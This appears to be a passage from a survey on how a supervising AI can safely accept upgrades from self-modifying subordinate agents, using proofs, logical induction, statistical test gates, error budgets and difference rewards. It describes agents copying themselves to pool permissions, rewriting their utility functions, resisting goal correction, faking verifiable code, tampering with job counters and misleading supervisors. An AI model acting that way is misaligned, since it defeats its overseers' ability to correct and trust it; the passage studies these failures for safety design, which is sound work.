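Checking each successor separately may not limit the damage if agents can copy themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that sibling copies can each claim the same quota or combine permissions that are harmless separately. If A creates a second copy of itself with the same 45 kW allowance, each copy has no more permissions than the original, but the two copies and B can together draw 135 kW. Zhu and Wang therefore count the authority of all active descendants together and do not restore spent authority when an agent reverts to an earlier version. Their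 proofs assume that every action passes through the authorisation system and that its records of descent are complete. The planner would have to keep such records for the whole facility, because the problem cannot be detected from any single upgrade.

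## Accepting changes on probability instead of proof

The planner could approve worker A's upgrade because it is very probably good, without proving that it is. An agent that reasons this way avoids the Löbian obstacle. It can't consistently endorse everything it will ever prove, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a weaker kind of self-trust that it can have. The agent can consistently believe that if it later considers φ 95% likely, then φ is at least about 95% likely, as long as it knows its later probabilities only to limited precision.

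Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong, who pointed out this escape, did not prove that probabilistic agents would approve their successors. Even without the obstacle, the planner still needs a reason to trust a successor. It can assign a 99% probability to a dangerous upgrade being safe without breaking the laws of probability, as long as its other probabilities are consistent with that one. Small doubts also add up. If each of 100 successive upgrades independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%.

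### Prices for unproven statements

Suppose the planner has A's code and wants to know how much power A's scheduler will request at step 10,000. The code determines the answer, but the planner may not have time to compute it. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical consequence as of the facts that imply it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time.

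"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a logical sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents on day n means that the reasoner considers φ 70% likely that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell each day, and their running time may grow only polynomially with n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a market with computable prices that no such trader can exploit.

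For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day can lose only a limited amount before the theorem appears, and then gains 50 cents every day. A logical inductor must therefore raise this price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then finds prices for day n at which this trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, so its total gain never reaches $1. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price causes only a small change in orders.

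Logical inductors can recognise patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose A's scheduler never requests more than 55 kW, but the planner's axioms don't prove this in general. Each claim that "the request at step n is at most 55 kW" can still be proved by running the scheduler to step n. The inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches $1, even if that run would take centuries. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares cheaply. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

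The same mechanism gives a limited form of trust in stronger proof systems. For any computable function f, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect, by day n, that no proof of length up to f(n) in a given consistent system ends in a contradiction, even if that system is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Such a planner could therefore come to expect no contradictions from the controller's PA<sub>2</sub> at any length it can specify. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1.

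### Trusting one's future beliefs

The self-trust theorem compares the inductor's beliefs on day n with those it will have on a later day, f(n):

E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × I<sub>n</sub>] ≳ p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>[I<sub>n</sub>]

E<sub>n</sub> is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. The weight I<sub>n</sub> is 1 if the inductor's later probability for φ<sub>n</sub> will be clearly above p<sub>n</sub>, 0 if it will not be above p<sub>n</sub>, and between 0 and 1 if it will be only slightly above. Dividing both sides by E<sub>n</sub>[I<sub>n</sub>] shows roughly what the inequality means. If the inductor considers φ 30% likely but then learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it should immediately raise its probability to at least 95%. When the inductor thinks such a change of mind is very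 improbable, both sides are close to 0 and the inequality barely constrains its current probabilities.

The gradual weight avoids a paradox. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow I will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If tomorrow's probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so a reasoner would be wrong to defer to tomorrow's belief in that case. A logical inductor assigns φ a very low probability if it is told that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 50%, but roughly 50% if it is told only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50%.

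The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks to zero as n grows. For every tolerance there is a day N after which the inequality holds to within that tolerance, but the theorem sets no limit on N. A planner that decides on one upgrade a day makes 3,650 decisions in ten years, and all of them may come before N. The definition of a logical inductor permits this because a trader that makes a large but finite profit does not count as exploiting the market. The planner can therefore hold a bad belief about any particular upgrade without violating the guarantee.

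Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently and does not select which questions should get more computation.

Self-trust also concerns the inductor's own future beliefs, while the planner has to decide whether to rely on A's. The comparison with Hardy and Ramanujan is closer to the planner's situation, but that result assumes every claim in the sequence is a theorem. If A makes 10,000 true claims and then a false one, the result does not limit the damage from believing the false claim.

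### Trust as the absence of a wish to modify

Demski and colleagues look for a reason for trust in how agents make decisions. They consider two decision points and say that one, the trustor, trusts the other, the trustee, if the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two decision points can belong to different agents, but the theorems assume a single utility function.

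The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so that agent would have had a reason to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

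An agent using Dai's UDT 1.0 chooses the best action separately for each observation, while an agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent must choose a red or green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for choosing one of each. The agent chooses green both times if it uses UDT 1.1, but may choose red under UDT 1.0 because it expects its other choice to be red.

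In this model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. A policy's effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Constructing it means replacing each self-modifying action with an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits, then writing the forced responses into the policy, and repeating both steps until no self-modification remains.

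The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This rules out, for example, worlds that punish an agent for its programming language. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that is just as good and involves no self-modification.

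Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so the agent at one decision point never has to trust itself at another. UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect but needs a second assumption, Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its actions must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. The button problem violates this assumption. An agent that chooses red twice would do better by choosing green twice, but changing only one choice to green would reduce its payment from $5 to nothing.

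Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, Policy Fairness would make its effective policy equally good overall, and Policy Coordination would then make the corresponding harmless action at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

The authors are dissatisfied with this theorem too, because the agent trusts itself through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its decision procedure instead. The theorem allows only self-modifications that change one response and do not force further self-modifications. Suppose that, on observation o, the agent considers a self-modification m that would force a response r to another observation, o′.

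1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, m is worth as much as its harmless imitation combined with response r.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of responses to o and o′, where the response to o is not a self-modification.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if a calculation of the best pair determines its response to o′.
4. By a new coordination assumption, the agent is certain that its usual decision rule would choose the same response to o′.
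5. The agent knows that it will follow its usual rule, so some ordinary action on observation o is worth at least as much as m.

The agent does not need to know which response it will choose, but Step 3 is still a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present all three theorems as mathematical sketches.

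### Where the assumptions fail between levels

Coordination is especially doubtful when the trustor and trustee have different utility functions. Suppose A will have to choose between 45 kW and 55 kW at noon. A values only its own speed, so its decision rule selects 55 kW. If B has already moved to 55 kW, the planner prefers that A stay at 45 kW. Even if the planner knows A's decision rule perfectly, step 4 of the argument fails because the rule does not select the best response for the planner. The planner therefore has a reason to modify A.

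Fairness would be doubtful even if everyone shared a utility function, because the planner's gate reads code. Two versions of A may behave identically while only one has a proof the gate accepts, so A could benefit from rewriting itself to be easier to verify. The fairness assumption also excludes a common reason for upgrades, which is to compute the same answers with less power.

Logical induction does not yet supply the missing account of beliefs. UDT acts on the beliefs an agent had before it learned anything, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional conditions on those beliefs would allow a better theorem, but they have not proved one. Even a complete theorem would only describe when an agent would not want to modify another, so the planner would still need evidence about the particular upgrade that A has submitted.

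### Accepting an upgrade on test results

A statistical gate accepts an upgrade when tests show an improvement, under a rule that limits the probability of accepting an upgrade that isn't better to at most α. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gates of this kind in place of the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. Each test gives the current and proposed versions the same randomly drawn task, scores each from 0 to 1, and records the difference.

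In the simplest version, the gate fixes the proposal, the number of tests n and the error rate α before any results come in. It accepts the proposal if the average difference exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). With 10,000 tests and an error rate of 0.001, for example, the proposed version must score at least 0.037 higher on average.

The gate must not keep adding tests until the result passes, because every extra look gives a bad upgrade another chance to pass by luck. Wu and colleagues describe a betting test that lets a supervisor check results as they arrive. The gate starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the proposed version in each test. If that version is no better, the gate's expected wealth never rises, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, the allowed error rate. The gate can therefore accept the version as soon as its wealth reaches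 that amount. With an error rate of 0.001 and half its money staked each time, the gate would need 18 consecutive wins by the largest possible margin to reach the required $1,000.

### An error budget for the whole hierarchy

Even a small error rate becomes a substantial risk over many updates. Lu proves that the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the individual tests' error rates. The tests need not be independent, but each error rate must hold given everything that happened earlier, including rejections an agent may have learned from.

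Suppose the worker, planner and controller levels each test 100 updates, with an error rate of 0.001 per test. The bound on the chance of at least one false acceptance is 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. If all 300 updates were bad and the errors were independent, the actual chance could reach 0.26, which is not far below the bound. To lower the bound to 0.05, each test needs an error rate of 0.05/300, or about 0.00017.

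These figures count every test, including those that end in rejection. If each level tests ten proposals for every update it accepts, 300 accepted updates require 3,000 tests, and the error rate per test has to fall to about 0.000017. All the gates also have to share one limit on total risk, because three levels with separate limits of 0.05 have a combined bound of 0.15. The shares need not be equal, so the site could reserve a smaller one for changes to the controller, where a mistake might affect everything below it.

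A system with no planned end needs error rates that decrease quickly enough for their sum never to exceed the budget, because it has no fixed number of tests to divide the budget by. Wu and colleagues suggest δ/[k(k + 1)] for test number k, where δ is the total budget, while Lu mentions δ/2<sup>k</sup>. The following figures are for a budget of 0.05.

| Rule | Error rate for test 1 | Test 10 | Test 300 |
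|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 300 tests | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| 0.05/[k(k + 1)] | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.00000055 |
| 0.05/2<sup>k</sup> | 0.025 | 0.000049 | 2.5 × 10<sup>−92</sup> |

The choice of rule affects how many tests the gate needs later in the run. To accept update 300 on the same average improvement, the simple gate needs about 1.7 times as many tests under the second rule as under equal shares, and 24 times as many under the third. Wu and colleagues require the gate to reserve its error rate before any results come in and to record interrupted tests. Otherwise, a restart could reset the count without notice.

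### The price of fewer errors

Reducing the error rate from 0.001 to 0.00017 only slightly increases the number of tests needed. The test counts in the table come from a formula by Wu and colleagues and are high enough to give a real improvement a 90% chance of acceptance. Other testing methods may need fewer tests.

| True average improvement | Tests at an error rate of 0.001 | Tests at 0.00017 |
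|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 13,700 | 16,000 |
| 0.01 | 344,000 | 399,000 |

Small improvements take many tests to confirm at either rate. A facility that improves through many small upgrades may reject most of them because it can't run enough tests.

Wu and colleagues compared several gates on a task in which a program chose how finely to divide an interval when estimating integrals. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals each. A gate that used only eight quick tests made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the sequences and finished with 75.8% of the problems solved. The gate with an error budget made no false acceptances and finished with 77.7% solved, but used almost nine times as many tests. A gate that allowed a 5% error rate on every proposal, with no overall budget, did equally well with slightly fewer tests.

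On a set of artificial problems, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of upgrades that made no difference, rather than harmful ones. It also blocked some useful upgrades and required more tests, so its benefit depends on how serious a false acceptance would be.

The researchers also tried the method on a neural network that classifies images. The gate accepted the first update, which raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It then rejected a second update trained from the improved network. That update had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development but was slightly worse in the confirmation test. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to estimate its error rate.

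Wu and colleagues prove that if the total budget is finite and there is a fixed limit on how strongly one round of evidence can favour an upgrade, the expected number of accepted upgrades is finite, even if the system runs forever. To keep improving, the facility would have to collect stronger evidence for later upgrades. Starting a new budget would also allow more upgrades, but the original guarantee would no longer hold.

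### Errors outside the budget

The calculations assume that each test has its stated error rate. Lu shows how a reused test can violate this assumption even if its contents stay secret. Suppose the gate always uses the same hidden job, chosen at random from 1,000, and each of A's proposals can do only one job, which no earlier proposal could do. The first proposal has a 0.001 chance of passing. After 950 rejections, only 50 jobs remain, so the next proposal has a 0.02 chance. The gate must therefore draw new random tests after A has fixed each proposal.

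Repeating an unreliable judgement helps only if the errors are independent. According to Lu's formula, if a judge wrongly accepts any given bad upgrade at most a third of the time, taking a majority vote of 157 independent judgements on each of 300 proposals could meet the 0.05 budget. But a language model that consistently overlooks one kind of fault may make the same mistake in all 157 votes.

Tests may also differ from real operation. Lu therefore adds an allowance b to the improvement that the gate requires, where b is the most that the tests might overstate the real gain. If the planner tests A alone, b has to cover any gain lost when B competes with A for power. The value of b can't be determined from the test results, and if it is too small, running more tests only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

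A good average score is also weak evidence that an upgrade won't cause rare disasters. Suppose an upgrade exceeds the power limit once in every million jobs. To rule out failures at that rate with an error rate of 0.00017, the planner would have to observe about 8.7 million jobs without a failure. Proving that A includes a working power limiter would take much less work, so it makes sense to require proofs for fixed limits and use statistics to judge speed.

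Finally, the guarantee requires that upgrades can't alter the gate, its test data or its record of how much of the error budget has been used. Wu and colleagues keep these in a protected layer and require a separate argument for any change to them. In the hierarchy, the controller could test a new gate for the planner, but the old gate's error rate would not apply to it. The controller would have to establish a new rate and count the new gate's tests against what remains of the shared error budget.

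## When each level has its own utility function

Suppose workers A and B share a disk, and A proposes an upgrade that reads data in larger blocks. A would speed up from 100 to 110 jobs per hour, but B would wait for the disk more often and slow from 100 to 80. A can correctly prove that the upgrade raises its own utility u<sub>A</sub>, which depends only on its own speed. But the planner's utility u<sub>P</sub> depends on their total speed, which would fall from 200 to 190. A's proof is valid and its axioms are true, so re-checking it would not protect the planner, which needs a proof about u<sub>P</sub> instead.

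*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes vertical misalignment, between goals on different levels of a hierarchy, from horizontal misalignment, between parties that serve the same higher goal but work against each other. The disk upgrade involves both because it harms the planner above A and the worker on the same level as A.

### The alignment condition

The planner could rely on A's proof if every change to A that raised u<sub>A</sub> also raised u<sub>P</sub>, or at least did not lower it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define a stronger, two-way version. They call a system factored if, for every agent i and any two starting states z and z′ that differ only in agent i,

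g<sub>i</sub>(z) ≥ g<sub>i</sub>(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

Here g<sub>i</sub> is the agent's utility and G is the utility of the whole system, both evaluated over everything that follows from the starting state. In a factored system, a change to one agent raises that agent's utility exactly when it raises G, so a gate that accepted exactly the changes that raise g<sub>i</sub> would be sound and complete with respect to G. The one-way version prevents harm, but A might never propose some changes that would help the planner.

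The weaker requirement that G rise whenever every agent's utility rises is not enough. The facility already meets it, since the total goes up if both workers speed up. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses road traffic as an example. Each driver wants to arrive quickly, and G is the sum of the drivers' utilities, so anything that helps all of them raises G. Rush-hour traffic is still slow because each driver acts to shorten their own trip, regardless of the effect on others.

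Even a factored system offers limited protection. The condition covers only changes to one agent at a time. If no single change can raise any agent's utility, no single change can raise G either, but changing A and B together still might, as in the problem with the red and green buttons. The condition also allows A to reduce B's utility by any amount, provided that G gains.

Alignment also does not automatically pass up through several levels. Suppose the site controller's utility is the total work minus the cost of electricity, and the planner's program only chooses between schedules that use the same amount of power. Any change to the planner that raises u<sub>P</sub> then also raises the controller's utility. But if A finds an upgrade that adds 10 units of work per hour and uses extra electricity that costs the equivalent of 15 units, the upgrade raises u<sub>P</sub> by 10 and lowers the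 controller's utility by 5. To ensure that alignment extends to the controller, the designers would have to prove the condition between planner and controller for every change to the planner or to anything beneath it.

### The robot and the two doors

Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives an exact account of how each part of a task can be done optimally while the whole task is not. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. In Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), a programmer splits the task into subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends and a pseudo-reward, an extra score for the state in which it ends. The program uses the pseudo-reward only to learn that subtask.

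The value of choosing action a in state s during subtask i splits into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward while a runs, and C is the expected reward for completing i afterwards. In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi is one move from its passenger. The move and the pickup each have a reward of −1. Delivery then adds 12, a reward of 20 minus 8 in penalties, so the state is worth −1 − 1 + 12 = 10. The hierarchy can therefore represent the value of the whole task exactly, and any loss comes from what each subtask maximises.

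Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that the hierarchy allows. He calls a policy *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

His example is a robot that starts in a left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. Each move has a reward of -1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The first subtask is to leave the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door, and the second is to reach the goal from whichever door the robot used.

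Suppose the robot is 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one. The exit subtask uses the lower door because it is closer, and the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Through the upper door it would take 4 + 2 = 6. The policy of using the nearest door is therefore recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. If the robot had been using the upper door, a gate that checked only the exit subtask's own utility would accept a switch to the lower door, based on a correct proof that the robot would leave the room 2 moves sooner, even though it would reach its goal 2 moves later.

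Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one solves the problem. The exit subtask then compares −4 − 2 = −6 with −2 − 6 = −8 and takes the upper door. But the programmer has to know what each door is worth to the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them by solving the hierarchy repeatedly. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy but isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another option, giving a subtask more information about its context as a parameter. The level above could then pass the choice of door to the exit subtask.

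Another problem in Dietterich's paper matters for a gate. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the right-room subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot keeps moving between the two rooms forever. Every subtask finishes in the fewest possible moves, but the liveness property "the robot reaches the goal" fails.

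The other problem is ties. If a robot is 3 moves from each of two doors, the exit subtask scores both the same, even though the whole trip takes 5 moves through one and 9 through the other. Dietterich breaks ties in a fixed order so that the levels above can learn from a definite policy. A gate that accepts any change that doesn't lower a worker's utility, as the relaxed version of the Gödel machine does, would accept a switch from the 5-move route to the 9-move one.

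Dietterich still aims for recursive optimality because it lets the program solve each subtask without knowing where it will be used. Several parts of a hierarchy can then share a subtask, and each subtask can ignore irrelevant facts. For example, the taxi should drive to a location by the same route whether or not it has a passenger. The hierarchy saves storage only if its subtasks ignore such facts. Otherwise, it has to store 14,000 values, compared with 3,000 for a single flat table.

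### Difference rewards

Designers can also change the utility function so that the system becomes factored. The obvious method is to give every agent G itself. Another is a difference reward, which subtracts from G a term that the agent's own choices cannot affect. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* writes it in this general form:

U<sub>i</sub>(z) = G(z) − D(z<sub>−i</sub>)

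Here z<sub>−i</sub> describes everything except agent i's move. If only that move changes, D stays the same, so U<sub>i</sub> and G change by the same amount. Every utility of this form is therefore factored.

In a facility with 100 workers, the total changes for many reasons unrelated to A, so A learns little from it about the effect of its own choices. Subtracting a well-chosen D removes much of that variation. The planner would then also need fewer tests to detect a real improvement in A.

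Wolpert and colleagues choose D by "clamping", which means taking the record of what happened, setting the agent's part to a fixed value such as zero, and computing G again. The figures below show clamping applied to the disk upgrade, assuming B would complete 120 jobs per hour if A were switched off.

| Amount subtracted from the total | A's score before | A's score after | Does the upgrade look better? |
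|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 190 | No |
| B's recorded output | 200 − 100 = 100 | 190 − 80 = 110 | Yes |
| B's output with A switched off | 200 − 120 = 80 | 190 − 120 = 70 | No |

Clamping only A's jobs gives the second row, which is A's original selfish utility. The calculation goes wrong because B's recorded output depends on A. The theorem that Wolpert and colleagues state requires clamping everything the agent affects. Since A affects all of B's output, doing so would leave nothing to subtract, and A would again share the planner's utility.

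To compute a clamped reward, the designer must know G, have the full record of the system's states, and know which other agents A affects and when. The designer doesn't need to know how the facility would have run without A, because clamping overwrites entries in the record even if the resulting history is impossible. Computing the third row does require that knowledge, which would have to come from a simulation or a trial with A switched off.

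Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a problem in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar each week. A night is worth most with six visitors and almost nothing when crowded. When each agent received an equal share of its night's value, the total was poor and got worse over time, even though these shares add up exactly to G. Giving every agent G as its reward and using the difference reward both eventually led to the best possible total. When all nights counted equally, this took 6,500 weeks with G, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward.

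After 2,000 weeks, a typical run with the difference reward had six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The total was 13.05, compared with 6.01 for agents that shared G and 3.25 for those that split the value of their night. The result shows how heavily a factored system can sacrifice some agents to raise the total. Clamping an agent's own choice was a good enough approximation here because the agents affect each other only slightly, but it would not be for two workers competing for one disk.

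Teams of language models face the same difficulty. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), difference rewards for such agents require rerunning the environment or approximating it with a model. One method, C3, estimates how the outcome would have changed if a particular message had been missing or different. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow.

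Removing an agent can also give a misleading measure of its contribution. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of an image, and another combines their findings into a report. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the change in score depended partly on how well the combining agent handled unfamiliar input. Switching A off for an hour would similarly test how well B copes alone.

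### Subordinates that rewrite their own goals

Even a carefully designed utility function gives no guarantee if A can replace it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues study this case in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

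Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values its future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function but predicts how its modified self will act.

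Suppose each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous one's, so that a constant reward of r per step is worth 10r in total. The agent currently averages 0.5 per step. After the rewrite, any move would satisfy it, so its average would fall to 0.1.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
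| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Such an agent needs no penalty for modifying itself, and a penalty could also discourage harmless changes that save computing time.

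The gate must fix in advance which utility function the theorem is about. Otherwise, a hedonistic worker could submit a valid proof that its next version will have the highest possible utility, as measured by the function that version will use. A Gödel machine fixes the function by judging every rewrite with its present utility function, but the planner should ask for a theorem about u<sub>P</sub>, or about a function that it has already shown to be aligned with u<sub>P</sub>.

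A realistic worker also keeps a bad goal. Suppose the planner wants to replace u<sub>A</sub> with a difference reward so that A will stop using the larger disk blocks. Judged by u<sub>A</sub>, A would lose 10 jobs per hour from the replacement. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist such corrections, and that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will want to stop learning. The planner therefore can't require A's approval before changing A's goal.

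The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that what an agent observes does not depend on its self-modifications. A supervisor that reads code violates this assumption. If the planner gave a faster disk only to workers whose code contained the difference reward, A could gain speed by adopting that reward. It could gain even more from code that merely appeared to contain it. An agent that leaves its utility function alone may still tamper with the function's inputs. For example, a worker could keep u<sub>A</sub> unchanged but alter the counter that records its finished jobs.

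### Robust delegation and subsystem alignment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss these problems for agents that are part of the world they act on. They use the term robust delegation for the problem of building a more capable successor that still pursues the original agent's goals. The original agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor is more intelligent. The planner is in a similar position when A's next version understands the facility better than the planner. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the same situation in economic terms. A subagent has information that is hard for its principal to observe and may have different goals, so it can benefit from reporting selectively.

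If the planner can't write down exactly what it wants, it has to give A a proxy. Strong optimisation of a proxy tends to exaggerate small differences from the real goal (Goodhart's law). Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization as one way to limit the damage. Suppose the planner has a trusted source of upgrades for which the proxy overstates the real value by at most c on average. If it picks at random from the top fraction f of that source, the expected overstatement is at most c/f. With c = 0.5 jobs per hour, the limit is 5 jobs per hour when choosing from the top 10%, and 50 when choosing from the top 1%.

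This limit holds without proof that the proxy is aligned, but someone has to supply the trusted source and estimate c. Demski and Garrabrant also note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep this rule when it modifies itself. The controller would have to impose it on the planner from outside.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent or each other. A program that builds houses may create a subagent for the stairs. That subagent should care about stairs only as parts of houses, so its goal must "point back" to the main one. But if it carried the whole main goal, it would be a second house builder, and dividing the task would have saved no work. A simple pointer to the main goal can also fail, because a worker whose goal is "whatever the planner scores highly" can succeed by doing good work, by misleading the planner, or by changing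 what the planner scores highly.

Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while an agent's parts have similar abilities. If the part that chooses actions becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it may find it easier to fool that part than to achieve anything. A planner that relies on outsmarting A has this weakness, since A keeps improving. Checking proofs is safer in this respect because the checker does not need to be as capable as whatever wrote the proof.

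The hardest case is a goal that nobody chose. If A finds its upgrade by searching through many programs, the result may itself be an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. Its goal only has to be useful in the situations the search tested. In their example, a search for a good pizza maker finds one that enjoys kneading dough. Nobody has written this goal down, so the planner can't prove that it is aligned with u<sub>P</sub>.

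### Separate goals or one shared utility

Separate goals are easier to specify and often need much less information. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) considers routers that send data through a large network. If they all share one reward, each router must receive the throughput of the entire network at every step. In the bar problem, an agent with a difference reward needs to know only how many others came on the same night.

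One shared utility is always factored, so a proof that a change to A raises it is also a proof about the whole facility. But A must then prove something about B's reaction to the change. A difference reward does not avoid this work, because it changes by exactly as much as G does, so A can leave out only the parts of the facility that it does not affect. The choice of utility function can also help with learning only to a limited extent. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a collective in general can't be factored and also give every agent a utility that depends only on its own choices.

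It may be better to change the facility. If each worker had its own disk and nothing else connected them, B's speed would not depend on A. Any increase in A's speed would then raise the total by the same amount, and the planner could rely on A's selfish proof. Dietterich similarly observes that local and overall optimality do not conflict in his hierarchies when each subtask can end in only one state, such as leaving a room that has one door. Separating the workers requires a second disk, and removing a door can remove a useful shortcut.

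Where engineers can't separate the workers, they can try to choose rewards based on the behavior that results. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a principal selects rewards for a solver and an auditor according to how the two behave after adapting to them. The rewards need not resemble the principal's goal. But the calculation depends on how the agents respond to each reward, so the planner might have to repeat it whenever A changes how it learns or plans.

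*ARCANE* (2025) treats a manager and its workers in a similar way and measures misalignment by a "utility gap", the average squared difference between the workers' utility and the true utility. This is a poor test here because the alignment condition depends on the order of the outcomes, not their numerical values. A worker whose utility is the true utility plus 100 has a gap of 10,000 but ranks every upgrade correctly, while a worker with a tiny gap can rank two close alternatives in the wrong order.

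Experiments with language models suggest that dividing a task among agents can remove safeguards even if no one gives the agents a harmful goal. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with organisations in which a manager agent divided each task among subagents. When the task was to build a news recommendation system, single agents combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while organisations used a language model without explicit safeguards in 37 of 50. The paper concludes that "alignment does not compose by default" and that designers have to build global constraints into how the organisation divides and coordinates its work.

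*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of groups of agents and cautions that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The news experiment therefore can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of flaws that each agent already had. The distinction may matter little for a planner, since its real workers will have flaws too.

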